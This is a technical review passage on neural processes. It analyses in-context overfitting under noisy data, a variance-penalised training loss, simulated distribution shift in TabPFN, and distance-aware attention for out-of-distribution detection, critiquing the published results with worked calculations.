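The comparison included six models. Four were the plain latent neural process, the conditional neural process, and the attentive version of each. The other two, one with attention and one without, use bootstrapping, which resamples the context to produce several predictions. The table gives the plain and attentive latent models' average log-likelihood on clean targets from smooth random curves. The last row is for a revised loss discussed below.

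| Training data | Model | Level 0 | Level 0.3 | Level 0.6 | Level 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All clean | Plain | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.51 | −1.16 |
| All clean | Attentive | 0.85 | 0.04 | −2.73 | −8.83 |
| Noisy context, clean targets | Plain | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.33 | −0.83 |
| Noisy context, clean targets | Attentive | 0.85 | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.81 |
| All noisy | Plain | 0.43 | 0.17 | −0.40 | −0.99 |
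| All noisy | Attentive | 0.85 | 0.30 | −0.51 | −1.15 |
| All noisy, revised loss | Attentive | 0.85 | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.66 |

When trained on clean data, the attentive model has a large lead on clean contexts, but it loses that lead by noise level 0.3, and its score then drops sharply. A predictor that ignores the context and always returns a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 would average about −1.42, if the outputs have a standard deviation of 1. At noise level 0.6, the attentive model scores far below that, so its user would do better to ignore the readings.

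Adding noise to the training contexts recovers most of the lost performance. At noise level 0.3, it raises the attentive model's score from 0.04 to 0.45. The plain model improves only at higher levels, presumably because averaging already dilutes a few bad points. This is the best evidence for the view, since each comparison changes only the training contexts and keeps the architecture and test the same.

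Shapira and Rosenbaum conclude, a bit too broadly, that attention's larger capacity helps at every noise level when the training targets are clean. Their detailed results support this for the two attentive models with a latent variable, but the attentive model without one scored below the ordinary conditional neural process at level 0.6 (−0.36 against −0.33) and level 0.99 (−1.23 against −0.84).

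Clean training targets are often unavailable. Someone who has only real thermometers, for example, must train on noisy contexts and noisy targets, and the attentive model then again falls behind the plain one at noise level 0.6. Shapira and Rosenbaum also varied the size of the errors and the share of noisy points separately. Attention did best when either was low, and averaging when either was high.

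### In-context overfitting

Shapira and Rosenbaum call the attentive models' failure in-context overfitting, meaning that the model adapts too closely to the context set it is given. In ordinary overfitting, a network stores the noise of its training data in its weights. In-context overfitting can arise even when the weights contain no noise, and it occurs anew with every context set.

Standard training encourages this when the data is noisy. Researchers usually include the context points among the targets so that the model retains as much information about them as possible. The target value at a noisy context point contains the same error as the input, so the loss rewards the model for copying that error. At any other point, the error is independent of the context, so the model can't copy it. A model that averages the codes of all its context points can hardly reproduce one point's error,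 but a model with attention can do so easily.

Concentrated attention also averages out less noise. If the context outputs have independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, their sum with weights $a_i$ has error variance $\sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$. For three points, this is $0.51\sigma^2$ with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, compared with $0.33\sigma^2$ with equal weights.

The same sum of squares appears in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026), which analyses how attention learns linear functions from $N$ context examples when there are $K$ possible inputs. Noise on the context and the target adds two terms to the squared-error training loss:

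$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{2N}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_j^2\Big] + \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $A_j$ is the total attention weight on the $j$-th input. The left-hand term shrinks when attention spreads out, so noisy contexts push the network towards flatter weights during training. Clean contexts give no such push. The right-hand term comes from noise on the target, and no choice of weights can reduce it.

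Noisy targets add only a constant to the squared error. But they also affect the variance that a neural process predicts, because the log-likelihood is highest when that variance includes the target noise. This helps explain why scores on clean targets drop when the training targets are noisy, even if the predicted mean is just as good.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, looked at flattening the weights after training instead. The temperature $\tau$ divides the similarity scores before they become weights, so $a_i \propto \exp(s_i/\tau)$, and a very high temperature gives the plain average. They derived the temperature that minimises squared error for linear regression on $d$-dimensional inputs, using an approximation to ordinary attention that makes the algebra tractable. Suppose that at test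 time the inputs have variance $a$ in each dimension, the regression coefficients have variance $b$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. With a sequence of length $l$ (the context examples plus the target),

$$\tau_{\text{opt}} \approx a + \frac{1}{l}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{b} + a\,d\Big),$$

up to a factor that depends on the trained weights and is close to 1.

The best temperature rises with the noise, but the effect shrinks as the context grows. With 50 dimensions and $a = b = 1$, for example, the clean outputs have a variance of 50. Increasing the noise variance from almost zero to 50 then raises the best temperature from 2 to 3 when $l = 50$, but only from 1.1 to 1.2 when $l = 500$.

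In Demir and Doğan's simulations, a model set up for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moved further from the best possible linear prediction as the test noise grew, and correcting the temperature removed the difference. They saw a similar pattern in Llama 2, a 2023 language model, when some worked examples in its prompt had wrong answers. The best temperature rose with the share of wrong answers. These tests measure squared error or the rate of exact answers, so they support using flatter attention to improve predictions but don't test the stated uncertainty. Picking the temperature also requires knowing or estimating how the test data differ from the training data.

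The theoretical result that noise matters less with a longer context doesn't seem to carry over to attentive neural processes. When Shapira and Rosenbaum gave their models more noisy pixels of a face, the predictions sometimes got worse, most clearly for the attentive model with bootstrapping. A likely reason is that extra pixels only help if the model averages over them. If it attends mainly to the nearest pixel, a denser context only gives it a closer pixel that is just as noisy.

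### A loss for data that is never clean

Shapira and Rosenbaum made two changes to the training loss for the case in which all the data is noisy. They score only targets outside the context, which removes the reward for copying errors, and they penalise the average predicted variance $\bar\sigma^2$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid C,T)}\Big[\sum_{t \in T}\log p(y_t \mid x_t, z, C)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C,T)\,\|\,q(z \mid C)\big) + w\,\bar\sigma^2,$$

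where $T$ now excludes the context points.

Noisy data should make a model less certain, and the penalty is meant to shift some of that uncertainty from the variance at each point to the differences between sampled curves. With the standard loss, noisy training data raised the variance at every point while the sampled curves stayed close together, as if the function were known and only the measurements were noisy. Penalizing the variance pushes the model to represent more of its uncertainty through differences between the curves, and the plots for the revised model do show a wider spread of curves.

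On smooth curves at level 0.6, the revised attentive model scored −0.21, against −0.51 with the standard loss and −0.36 for the best of the six baselines. The advantage was similar on a rougher family of random curves. At level 0.99, the revised model even beat every model trained with clean targets (−0.66 against −0.78 for the best of them). The loss for those clean-target models still included context points, which may have lowered their scores.

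For CelebA faces, Shapira and Rosenbaum applied the revised loss to the stronger baseline, the attentive model with bootstrapping, and got the highest log-likelihood at every noise level. No model was trained on clean faces. The result is encouraging for data whose true distribution nobody can write down, although each configuration was run only once. In tests on the random curves, dropping either change lost a large part of the gain.

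Periodic functions were an exception, as the revised model outscored the standard attentive model only at noise levels above 0.3. Without noise, the revised model scored −0.586 and the standard model −0.508. At level 0.3, the scores were −0.622 and −0.582. The variance penalty probably did not cause the lower score without noise, because Shapira and Rosenbaum also tried a weight of zero. The more likely cause is the exclusion of the context points, which carry useful information when they are exact.

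### What the variance penalty does to a forecast

The penalty's effect on calibration depends on what the user wants to predict. Suppose a model's mean differs from the true temperature with an error variance of 0.10, and thermometer noise has a variance of 0.25. A new reading then differs from the predicted mean with a variance of 0.35. If the model states a variance of $v$ and the actual error variance is $e$, its expected log-likelihood is

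$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) - \frac{e}{2v}.$$

| Stated variance | Score on the true temperature | Score on noisy readings | Noisy readings inside the 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | −0.27 | −1.52 | 71% |
| 0.35 | −0.54 | −0.89 | 95% |

Ordinary training on noisy targets leads to a predicted variance of 0.35, which is right for the next reading. The penalty lowers the predicted variance, ideally to 0.10, which is right for the true temperature. Shapira and Rosenbaum evaluate on clean targets, so their scores favour the lower value. With that value, someone who compares forecasts with readings, for example to spot a failing thermometer, would raise false alarms on 29% of good readings instead of 5%. If the noise variance is known, adding it back to each predicted variance corrects this.

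A single penalty weight also can't be right at every target. If the log-likelihood and the penalty are both averages over targets, and the sampled curves are left aside, the loss is smallest where

$$v + 2wv^2 = e.$$

Bringing $v$ down from 0.35 to 0.10 requires a weight $w$ of 12.5, which is within the range of 0 to 50 that Shapira and Rosenbaum report. With the same weight, the stated variance is 0.15 in a wide gap between thermometers, where the mean has an error variance of 0.50, and 0.09 right beside a thermometer, where the error variance is only 0.02. The penalty therefore shrinks the difference in stated variance between places where the mean is accurate and places where it isn't.

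The missing uncertainty in the gap has to come from the spread of the sampled curves. That spread may well be wide enough, but checking it would take a measure of coverage by distance from the context, since an average log-likelihood over all targets doesn't show it. A conditional neural process has no sampled curves, so with this penalty it would be overconfident in gaps even about the true temperature.

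The method may also need some clean data. Shapira and Rosenbaum chose the weight for each dataset and noise level by accuracy on validation data, but did not state whether the validation targets were clean. The best weight tended to rise with the noise, which suggests that they were, because by the calculation above, little or no penalty would score best on noisy targets. A small clean validation set is much easier to get than a clean training set, but a user with only noisy sensors may have neither.

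### When the noise is of another kind

The main objection to training on noise is that the noise in use may differ from the noise in training. Existing experiments on neural processes mostly don't test this case. Neither Shapira and Rosenbaum nor *DnNP* tested a noise-trained model at a noise level other than the one it was trained on, so their results don't show how it would do at twice that level.

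The type of noise can matter even more than the level. Suppose the other thermometers put the temperature at kilometre 4 at 17 °C, with a standard deviation of 1, and the thermometer there reads 27 °C. Consider two ideal models, both trained on noisy roads:

- In the first model's training, every thermometer had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. It predicts 25 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.45.
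- In the second model's training, 5% of thermometers were also broken, with errors of around 10 °C. It predicts 17.1 °C, with a standard deviation of about 1.

The first model gives the correct Bayesian answer for the roads it trained on. However, its low-uncertainty prediction of a hot spot at kilometre 4 is wrong unless the road really has one there.

One response is to train on as many kinds of data problems as possible. TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tabular data, is the largest such attempt. Its developers generated about 130 million artificial datasets and, according to *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), designed them to include missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns. Zhang and colleagues found that TabPFN outperformed local averaging and smoothing methods on classification problems with many wrong labels. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*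 points out that nobody can tell how much of this advantage comes from the training data and how much from the architecture without retraining the network on different data.

In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison for gradual change over time. They generated datasets from random systems of cause-and-effect equations, as TabPFN's developers do, and used a second random system to vary the strength of some relationships over time. The network received a time stamp with each example and had to predict later periods from earlier ones. They then compared it with an ordinary TabPFN on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets.

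Calibration improved on the later periods, with ECE falling from 0.164 to 0.126 on the artificial datasets and from 0.083 to 0.062 on the real ones. Accuracy improved much more on artificial data, from 0.665 for the strongest competitor to 0.754, than on real data, where it rose from 0.712 to 0.736. Helli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger shifts in the artificial data and partly to real shifts being more complicated. In an additional test, the gains came mainly from the simulated drift rather than the special encoding of time. So simulated shifts can improve calibration on real data when the real change resembles the simulation, as gradual drift over time does here.

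The drift-trained network does worse on other kinds of shift. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, retested it on 14 datasets with various shifts. Its performance on the shifted data fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where the shift was harmful. It did measurably worse on PACS, which contains pictures in different artistic styles, and on Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds. Changes of style or background are very different from the slow drift in cause and effect that the network was trained on. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) explains more generally that artificial tasks act as a prior, and that what a network learns from them may not transfer if they represent the real data poorly.

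Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a shift is harmful before relying on a network adapted to it. Their check briefly retrains the output layers to contradict the network's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some familiar, labelled examples. On familiar data these two goals conflict, and the loss on the labelled examples stays high. On badly shifted data the goals barely conflict, so an unusually low loss suggests harmful shift. The proof that this works applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues estimated it, so the support for moderate shifts is experimental.

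Simulated data can also teach a model what to reject, and here a poor simulation does even more harm. Wang and Yao (2021), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations with Neural Processes Family Members for Uncertainty Estimation*, used a neural process to fill in missing pixels and passed the completed image to a classifier with randomness built in. Inside the classifier, the image's features $x_t$ change according to

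$$dx_t = f(x_t, t)\,dt + g(x_0)\,dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is random motion and the network $g$ sets its strength. Training makes $g$ small for in-distribution images and large for OOD ones. The results then vary from run to run on OOD images, and this variation is the measure of model uncertainty. To obtain OOD images for training, Wang and Yao simply added normally distributed noise to the inputs.

This gave an AUROC of 99.7% when the familiar data were handwritten digits with 10% of their pixels missing and the foreign data were SVHN's house numbers. It gave 60.0% when CIFAR-10 photographs replaced the digits, and 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, when 90% of the photographs' pixels were missing. A Bayesian network that needs no simulated OOD images reached 92.6% in the easier CIFAR-10 test, although it classified only a fifth of the photographs correctly. $g$ probably learned to detect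 graininess, which the house numbers don't have.

Training a model to treat noise as out-of-distribution data also conflicts with training it to cope with noise. A model trained with Wang and Yao's method would treat a grainy photograph of a cat as something to reject, but might accept a sharp photograph of a house number.

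## The case for uncertainty that grows with distance from known data

Wang and Yao needed examples of foreign images to train their classifier. A model can do without such examples if its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the data it already has, as the variance of a Gaussian process does. An image of a house number would then count as foreign because it lies far from every training photograph, and nobody would have to guess in advance what foreign images look like.

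A neural process usually compares codes for its inputs rather than the inputs themselves. On this view, it can flag unfamiliar inputs only if inputs that are far apart also get codes that are far apart.

### How encoders distort distances

Venkataramanan and Denzler describe two ways an encoder can spoil the comparison. Feature collapse means different inputs get nearly the same code. A network trained to tell ten digits apart doesn't need the details that distinguish a letter B from an 8, so it may discard them, and no later layer can recover them. The B's code then lands close to those of the stored 8s. Over-sensitivity means a tiny change in the input, such as a faint smudge on a 3, moves the code so far that a familiar digit looks unfamiliar.

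An encoder $h$ avoids both problems if it is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for any two inputs

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|,$$

with $L_1$ and $L_2$ both positive. If $L_1 = 0.1$ and $L_2 = 1$, two inputs at a distance of 10 get codes between 1 and 10 apart. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound limits sensitivity.

The forerunner of this approach is SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It puts a Gaussian process on top of a network and applies spectral normalization to the layers below, which caps how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the network has residual links, so that each layer adds its result $g(x)$ to its own input $x$, the cap also prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same point. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much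 as its input, with $c < 1$, the layer multiplies every distance by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.9$, each layer preserves at least a tenth of any distance. Without residual links, a layer could send every input to the same point without exceeding the cap.

### Why dot-product attention stays confident far away

Good codes don't help if the model uses dot-product attention, because it ignores distance. It gives stored example $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(u_*^\top u_i/\sqrt{d})$, where $u_*$ and $u_i$ are the codes of the target and the example and $d$ is their dimension. Moving the target's code directly away from the origin multiplies all the dot products by the same factor, so the differences between them grow and the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring examples.

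Suppose two stored examples have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target has the code (1, 0.5). The example at (1, 0) gets a weight of 0.59. If the target moves to (10, 5), that weight rises to 0.97, and at (20, 10) it is 0.999. The target is then far from both examples, but the decoder receives almost exactly the code of one of them, as it would for a perfect match.

This explains the confident answer that Jung and colleagues saw in 2023 for their foreign point. With 100 examples in memory, equal weights would have been 0.01 each. Their chart of the dot-product weights needs a scale up to 0.8, while a scale up to 0.02 is enough for the attention they propose instead.

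### Kernel attention with sparsemax

The Multimodal Neural Process of Jung and colleagues has a separate memory and attention for each modality. It measures similarity with the radial basis function kernel, a standard choice for Gaussian processes, which they write as

$$\kappa(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{x - x'}{\ell^2}\right\|^2\right).$$

The lengthscale $\ell$ determines what counts as far. With $\ell = 1$, the kernel value is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

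The kernel values $k_1, \dots, k_N$ still have to become weights. The usual softmax takes $\exp(k_i)$ and divides by the total. Jung and colleagues use sparsemax, which picks the set of weights closest to the kernel values among all non-negative weights that sum to one. This amounts to subtracting the same number $b$ from every kernel value and replacing negative results with zero:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; k_i - b), \qquad \text{with } b \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

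The two rules give very different weights for 100 context points:

| Kernel values | Softmax weight on the best match | Sparsemax weight on the best match | Sparsemax weight on each other point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One is 1, the rest 0 | 0.027 | 1 | 0 |
| One is 0.5, the rest 0 | 0.016 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| All 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Kernel values lie between 0 and 1, so softmax can't give any example more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. Even a perfect match gets a weight of only $e/(e + 99) \approx 0.027$ when the other 99 examples have kernel values of 0. This is consistent with results on PIE, a real dataset of face images with 68 classes, where accuracy was 75% with the kernel and softmax and 95% with the kernel and sparsemax.

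Jung and colleagues prefer sparsemax because softmax gives a positive weight even to an infinitely distant example. That is a real advantage as long as some other example is close. When every example is far away, sparsemax also gives each of them a positive weight, because the weights must sum to one. More precisely, if the kernel values add up to $S \le 1$, the sparsemax weights are

$$a_i = k_i + \frac{1 - S}{N}.$$

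The shortfall $1 - S$ is split equally among all the stored examples, so as an input moves away from the data, its code turns smoothly into the average of the memory. The shortfall could also serve as a measure of unfamiliarity.

Receiving an average code is much safer than receiving the code of a single example. The memory holds equally many examples of each class, so its average should favour none of them strongly. The target also affects the decoder only through the attention weights, so all inputs far from the memory in every modality get essentially the same prediction. But the formulas don't guarantee that this prediction is uncertain, because it depends on what the decoder outputs for an average code rather than on a chosen prior, as it would in a Gaussian process.

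### Setting the lengthscale

If $\ell$ is too large, a house number counts as close to a cat. If it is too small, one cat counts as far from another. Jung and colleagues set it with a supervised contrastive loss, which rewards high kernel values between images of the same class and low ones between images of different classes. For each modality,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\sum_{i} \frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\kappa(x_i, x_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{n \neq i} \exp(\kappa(x_i, x_n)/\tau)},$$

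where $i$ runs over the training batch, $P(i)$ holds the other images of the same class as $i$, and $\tau$ is a fixed temperature. They add a penalty on the size of $\ell$ so that the region that counts as familiar stays tight around the data.

For a batch of 200 images with 20 from each of ten classes, the contrastive loss per image is $\log 199 \approx 5.3$ if the kernel values are all near 1 or all near 0. If they are 1 within each class and 0 between classes, the loss drops to about $\log 19 \approx 2.9$ at the temperature of 0.01 used for CIFAR-10-C. Minimising the loss therefore pushes $\ell$ away from values that make all the kernel values near 0 or all near 1.

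This loss uses only images from known classes, so it fits the lengthscale to the distances between classes such as cats and trucks. Those distances may be a poor guide to how far away an unknown class will be. The penalty on $\ell$ helps by making unfamiliar images count as farther away, but if it is too strong, the model will also treat new photographs of cats as if they belonged to an unknown class.

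### Detection with corrupted photographs as the known data

In the main detection experiment, half of each test set was CIFAR-10-C photographs, with three corruption types as the modalities, and the other half was images from SVHN or CIFAR-100. The Multimodal Neural Process reached an AUROC of 0.872 on SVHN and 0.786 on CIFAR-100. The next best method was the multi-view Gaussian process, which fits a Gaussian process to each modality and combines their predictions. It reached 0.803 and 0.748. The evidential Turing process, the only other neural process in the comparison, reached 0.780 and 0.695.

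SNGP scored 0.753 and 0.705. However, Jung and colleagues gave all models the same feature extractor and took only the Gaussian process layer from SNGP. The comparison therefore doesn't test spectral normalization, the part of SNGP that is supposed to keep distances meaningful.

They also replaced parts of their model one at a time. The ECE in this table is for the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Version | ECE | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
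| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model (kernel, sparsemax) | 0.011 | 0.872 | 0.786 |
| Kernel, softmax | 0.080 | 0.864 | 0.771 |
| Dot product, sparsemax | 0.055 | 0.837 | 0.765 |
| Dot product, softmax | 0.130 | 0.849 | 0.775 |
| Full model without the lengthscale loss | 0.019 | 0.822 | 0.746 |
| Full model with plain averaging of the modalities | 0.109 | 0.803 | 0.742 |
| Multi-view Gaussian process | 0.018 | 0.803 | 0.748 |

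Distance-based attention improved calibration much more than out-of-distribution detection. The full model's ECE is less than a tenth of that obtained with the dot product and softmax, which are standard in attentive neural processes, while its AUROC is only 0.023 higher on SVHN and 0.011 higher on CIFAR-100. Dot-product attention performed very poorly on the artificial two-class problem, but it detected real out-of-distribution images fairly well.

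The lengthscale also matters more than the choice of kernel. Without the loss that sets the lengthscale, kernel attention was worse at detecting out-of-distribution images than dot-product attention. The model's lead over the multi-view Gaussian process disappears when plain averaging of the modalities replaces its aggregation rule. By these numbers, the aggregation contributed more to the large difference in AUROC than the attention did, although Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention.

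The model has no protection against feature collapse. It computes distances between features from Inception v3, a network pretrained on ImageNet's thousand object classes. These features already separate many classes that are missing from CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 would be less likely to separate them.

### The Distance-informed Neural Process

Venkataramanan and Denzler presented the Distance-informed Neural Process at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It tackles feature collapse directly, by adding a penalty on the encoder's weight matrices to the training loss. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks differences in various directions. Write $m_l$ and $M_l$ for the smallest and largest singular values in layer $l$, and $[a]_+$ for $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty is then

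$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bi-Lip}} = \sum_{l} \Big( [\lambda_1 - m_l]_+^2 + [M_l - \lambda_2]_+^2 \Big).$$

They set $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. A layer with singular values between these limits adds nothing to the loss. Unlike spectral normalization, the penalty includes a term that discourages shrinking, so the network doesn't need residual links. It needs activation functions that are never completely flat, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

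The model then uses Laplace attention, which compares the codes $u = h(x)$ by distance:

$$a_c = \frac{\exp\big(-\|u_t - u_c\|/\sqrt{d_u}\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(-\|u_t - u_{c'}\|/\sqrt{d_u}\big)}.$$

Here $t$ is the target, $c$ a context point and $d_u$ the dimension of the codes. These weights determine a local latent variable $z_t$, which is specific to the target, in addition to the usual global one for the whole function. Its distribution is

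$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_{c} a_c\, \mu(x_c, y_c),\;\; \sum_{c} \exp\big(a_c\, \nu(x_c, y_c)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are neural networks. The decoder receives both latent variables and the target's code $u_t$.

### Do the attention weights vanish far from the data?

The attention weights can't all tend to zero when a target lies far from the context, because the denominator in their formula makes them sum to one for every target. With 100 context points, their average is always 0.01. This contradicts Venkataramanan and Denzler's claim that the weights do tend to zero there and that $z_t$ therefore returns to a standard normal distribution, which would give the model the built-in return to a prior that other neural processes lack.

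On the road with four thermometers, the weights instead stay the same as the target moves farther past kilometre 7. This example uses the positions themselves as codes, so $d_u = 1$. For a target at kilometre 15, the distances to the thermometers at kilometres 7, 4, 2 and 1 are 8, 11, 13 and 14, and the weights are 0.944, 0.047, 0.006 and 0.002. For a target at kilometre 500, all the distances are 485 larger. The extra factor $e^{-485}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the weights are exactly the same and the thermometer at kilometre 7 still gets 94% of the total.

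With more dimensions, the weights also settle into a fixed pattern. For a target very far away in the direction of a unit vector $v$, the distance to context point $c$ is approximately the target's distance from the origin minus $v^\top u_c$, and the weights approach

$$a_c \propto \exp\left(\frac{v^\top u_c}{\sqrt{d_u}}\right).$$

This is dot-product attention for a target at distance 1. Laplace attention therefore improves on the dot product by preventing the weights from becoming increasingly one-sided, but the weights don't vanish.

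The variance formula also has a problem. Even if every weight were zero, each context point would contribute $\exp(0) = 1$, so the variance with 100 context points would be 100 instead of 1. This may be a misprint, since the model's construction follows *The Functional Neural Process* (Louizos, Schutte and colleagues, 2019), which applies the exponential after summing. With that correction, zero weights would give a variance of 1. But the weights actually sum to one, so the variance for a distant target would be a weighted geometric mean of the individual context points' values. If those values were all 0.05, the variance would be 0.05 no matter how far the target was from the context points.

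All of this is calculated from the published formulas. The appendix describes the same attention step, with no special treatment of distant targets, but the released code could differ.

In the functional neural process, a target can have no links to the reference examples. The links are random, and a link to example $j$ appears with probability $\exp(-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|u_t - u_j\|^2)$, independently of the others. These probabilities need not add up to one. With 100 reference examples and a probability of 0.001 for each, the chance of having no links is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$. Without links, the latent variable has exactly the standard normal distribution. In the basic version, the decoder receives no other information about the target, so the prediction far from the data is constant. Louizos and colleagues point out that this hinders extrapolation, so they offer a second version whose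 decoder also receives the target's code $u_t$, which makes it behave more like an ordinary network. The Distance-informed Neural Process also has this direct path.

### The measured rise in entropy

Despite the problem with the formulas, the model became very uncertain on out-of-distribution images. Venkataramanan and Denzler trained all models on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 image network and used 100 random training images as the context at test time. The AUPRs are in percent and are comparable only within a column.

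| Model | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUPR, SVHN | Entropy, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 | Entropy, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.032 | 76.34 | 0.134 | 80.96 | 0.173 |
| Latent neural process | 0.025 | 85.66 | 0.951 | 87.33 | 0.735 |
| Attentive neural process | 0.020 | 93.69 | 1.419 | 87.11 | 0.891 |
| Distance-informed Neural Process | 0.011 | 97.05 | 2.279 | 90.58 | 1.167 |

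The average entropy on SVHN, 2.279, is so close to the maximum of 2.303 that the model must have given nearly every house number almost equal probabilities for all ten classes. At most one in ten can have had an entropy below about 2.07, or the average would be lower. On CIFAR-100, the average entropy of 1.167 corresponds to an even split among about three classes. This rise is much smaller, as expected for photographs that resemble the training data.

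Models trained on CIFAR-100 showed a similar pattern. The Distance-informed Neural Process had the lowest ECE, 0.082 against 0.103 for the next best model, and the highest AUPR on all three out-of-distribution datasets. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the ordinary classifier's, 69.3% against 70.0%.

The entropy may be high because distant images receive a mixture of codes from many classes. With $d_u = 256$, the formula divides distances by 16, so the weights are nearly equal unless the distances differ by roughly 16. The decoder may also be reacting to the target's own code, which the penalty may keep distinct from the codes of familiar images. Vanishing attention weights can't explain the high entropy if the implementation follows the formulas.

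Two further experiments suggest that detection depends on the target's code. Removing the local latent variable, and with it the attention, barely changed the AUPR on CIFAR-100, which was 90.59 compared with 90.58 for the full model. Increasing the context from 50 to 500 images changed the AUPR by less than 0.1, but it should have made a visible difference if detection depended on the distance to the context images. The local variable did improve calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.046 to 0.011.

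These experiments appear to use CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, so they don't show what happens on SVHN. A simple check would be to give all context images a weight of 0.01 at test time. If the entropy on SVHN stays near 2.28, the attention isn't responsible for it.

### What the distance penalty contributes

The best evidence for distance awareness is an ablation in which only the regularization of the encoder changes, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data:

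| Regularization | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.08 | 0.042 | 87.85 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.90 | 0.032 | 88.92 |
| Orthogonal | 90.96 | 0.034 | 88.64 |
| Spectral | 91.42 | 0.015 | 89.73 |
| Bi-Lipschitz | 91.97 | 0.011 | 90.58 |

Without regularization, the model was worse calibrated than the ordinary classifier, and its AUPR was only about half a point higher than the latent neural process's. Adding the bi-Lipschitz penalty raised the AUPR by 2.7 points and cut the ECE by almost three quarters, with hardly any loss of accuracy. The ECE fell steadily as the penalty's weight increased, from 0.042 at a weight of 0 to 0.023 at 0.1, 0.019 at 0.2 and 0.011 at 0.5, which is hard to explain by chance.

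The penalty also helped other architectures. Adding it to a convolutional neural process with a latent variable lowered the regression ECE on smooth random curves from 0.190 to 0.073.

But the ablation supports the argument about over-sensitivity more than the one about feature collapse. Spectral regularization only limits stretching, and VGG-16 has no residual links that would turn this into a limit on shrinking. Spectral regularization still achieved about two thirds of the AUPR improvement and almost nine tenths of the ECE improvement. The remaining AUPR difference is 0.85 points, and its significance depends on the units of the reported spread over ten runs, ±0.01. If the spread is in percentage points, the accuracies of ten separately trained networks differed by about one image in 10,000, which seems too small. If it is a fraction, the spread is a full point, which is larger than the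 difference.

The penalty against shrinking is also weak. Since $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, a layer that completely erases a direction adds only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the penalty. Even if every layer stays within the limits, the bounds multiply, so three layers can shrink a distance by a factor of 1,000 before counting the activation functions. For images, a strict lower bound is impossible. A CIFAR image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values and its code has 256, so some different images must share a code. At best, the encoder can keep real photographs apart.

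### Which distances should a network preserve?

Preserving distances more closely does not always improve results. Setting $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ comes closest to keeping all distances the same, and Venkataramanan and Denzler use it to illustrate their idea on two-dimensional points. On photographs, however, it did worse than the looser setting, with an ECE of 0.031 and an AUPR of 88.73. Orthogonal regularization, which also pushes the singular values towards 1, had nearly the same scores. Venkataramanan and Denzler conclude that tight limits leave the network too little flexibility.

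A likely reason is that the pixel distance between two images poorly reflects their difference in meaning. On a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, turning a 3 into an 8 might change 20 pixels from black to white, a distance of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. Faint noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every pixel moves the image by about $0.2 \times \sqrt{784} = 5.6$. An encoder that kept these distances exactly would place the noisy 3 farther from the original than the 8. To classify well, it has to shrink the differences that noise makes and enlarge those that distinguish digits, but it cannot learn from the known classes which differences will matter for a letter.

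This is a particular problem for a model that should also cope with corrupted inputs. The upper bound guarantees that a small amount of noise moves the code only a little. But heavy noise can move the code of a familiar photo as far as a change of subject would, so distance alone isn't enough to distinguish a badly corrupted photo of a cat from a photo of an unknown animal.

Distance preservation should work better for regression with one input, where distance has an obvious meaning, such as the distance between two positions on a road. Venkataramanan and Denzler show predictions beyond the training range of $[-2, 2]$ in which the attentive neural process is often too certain and their own model widens its intervals. They acknowledge that their model is sometimes overconfident there too, which they attribute to the bounds being only approximate. The formulas suggest another reason, since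 neither the attention weights nor the direct path to the decoder forces the intervals to widen. Their evidence outside the training range consists of plotted examples. Measuring coverage at increasing distances from that range would show how often the intervals widen enough.

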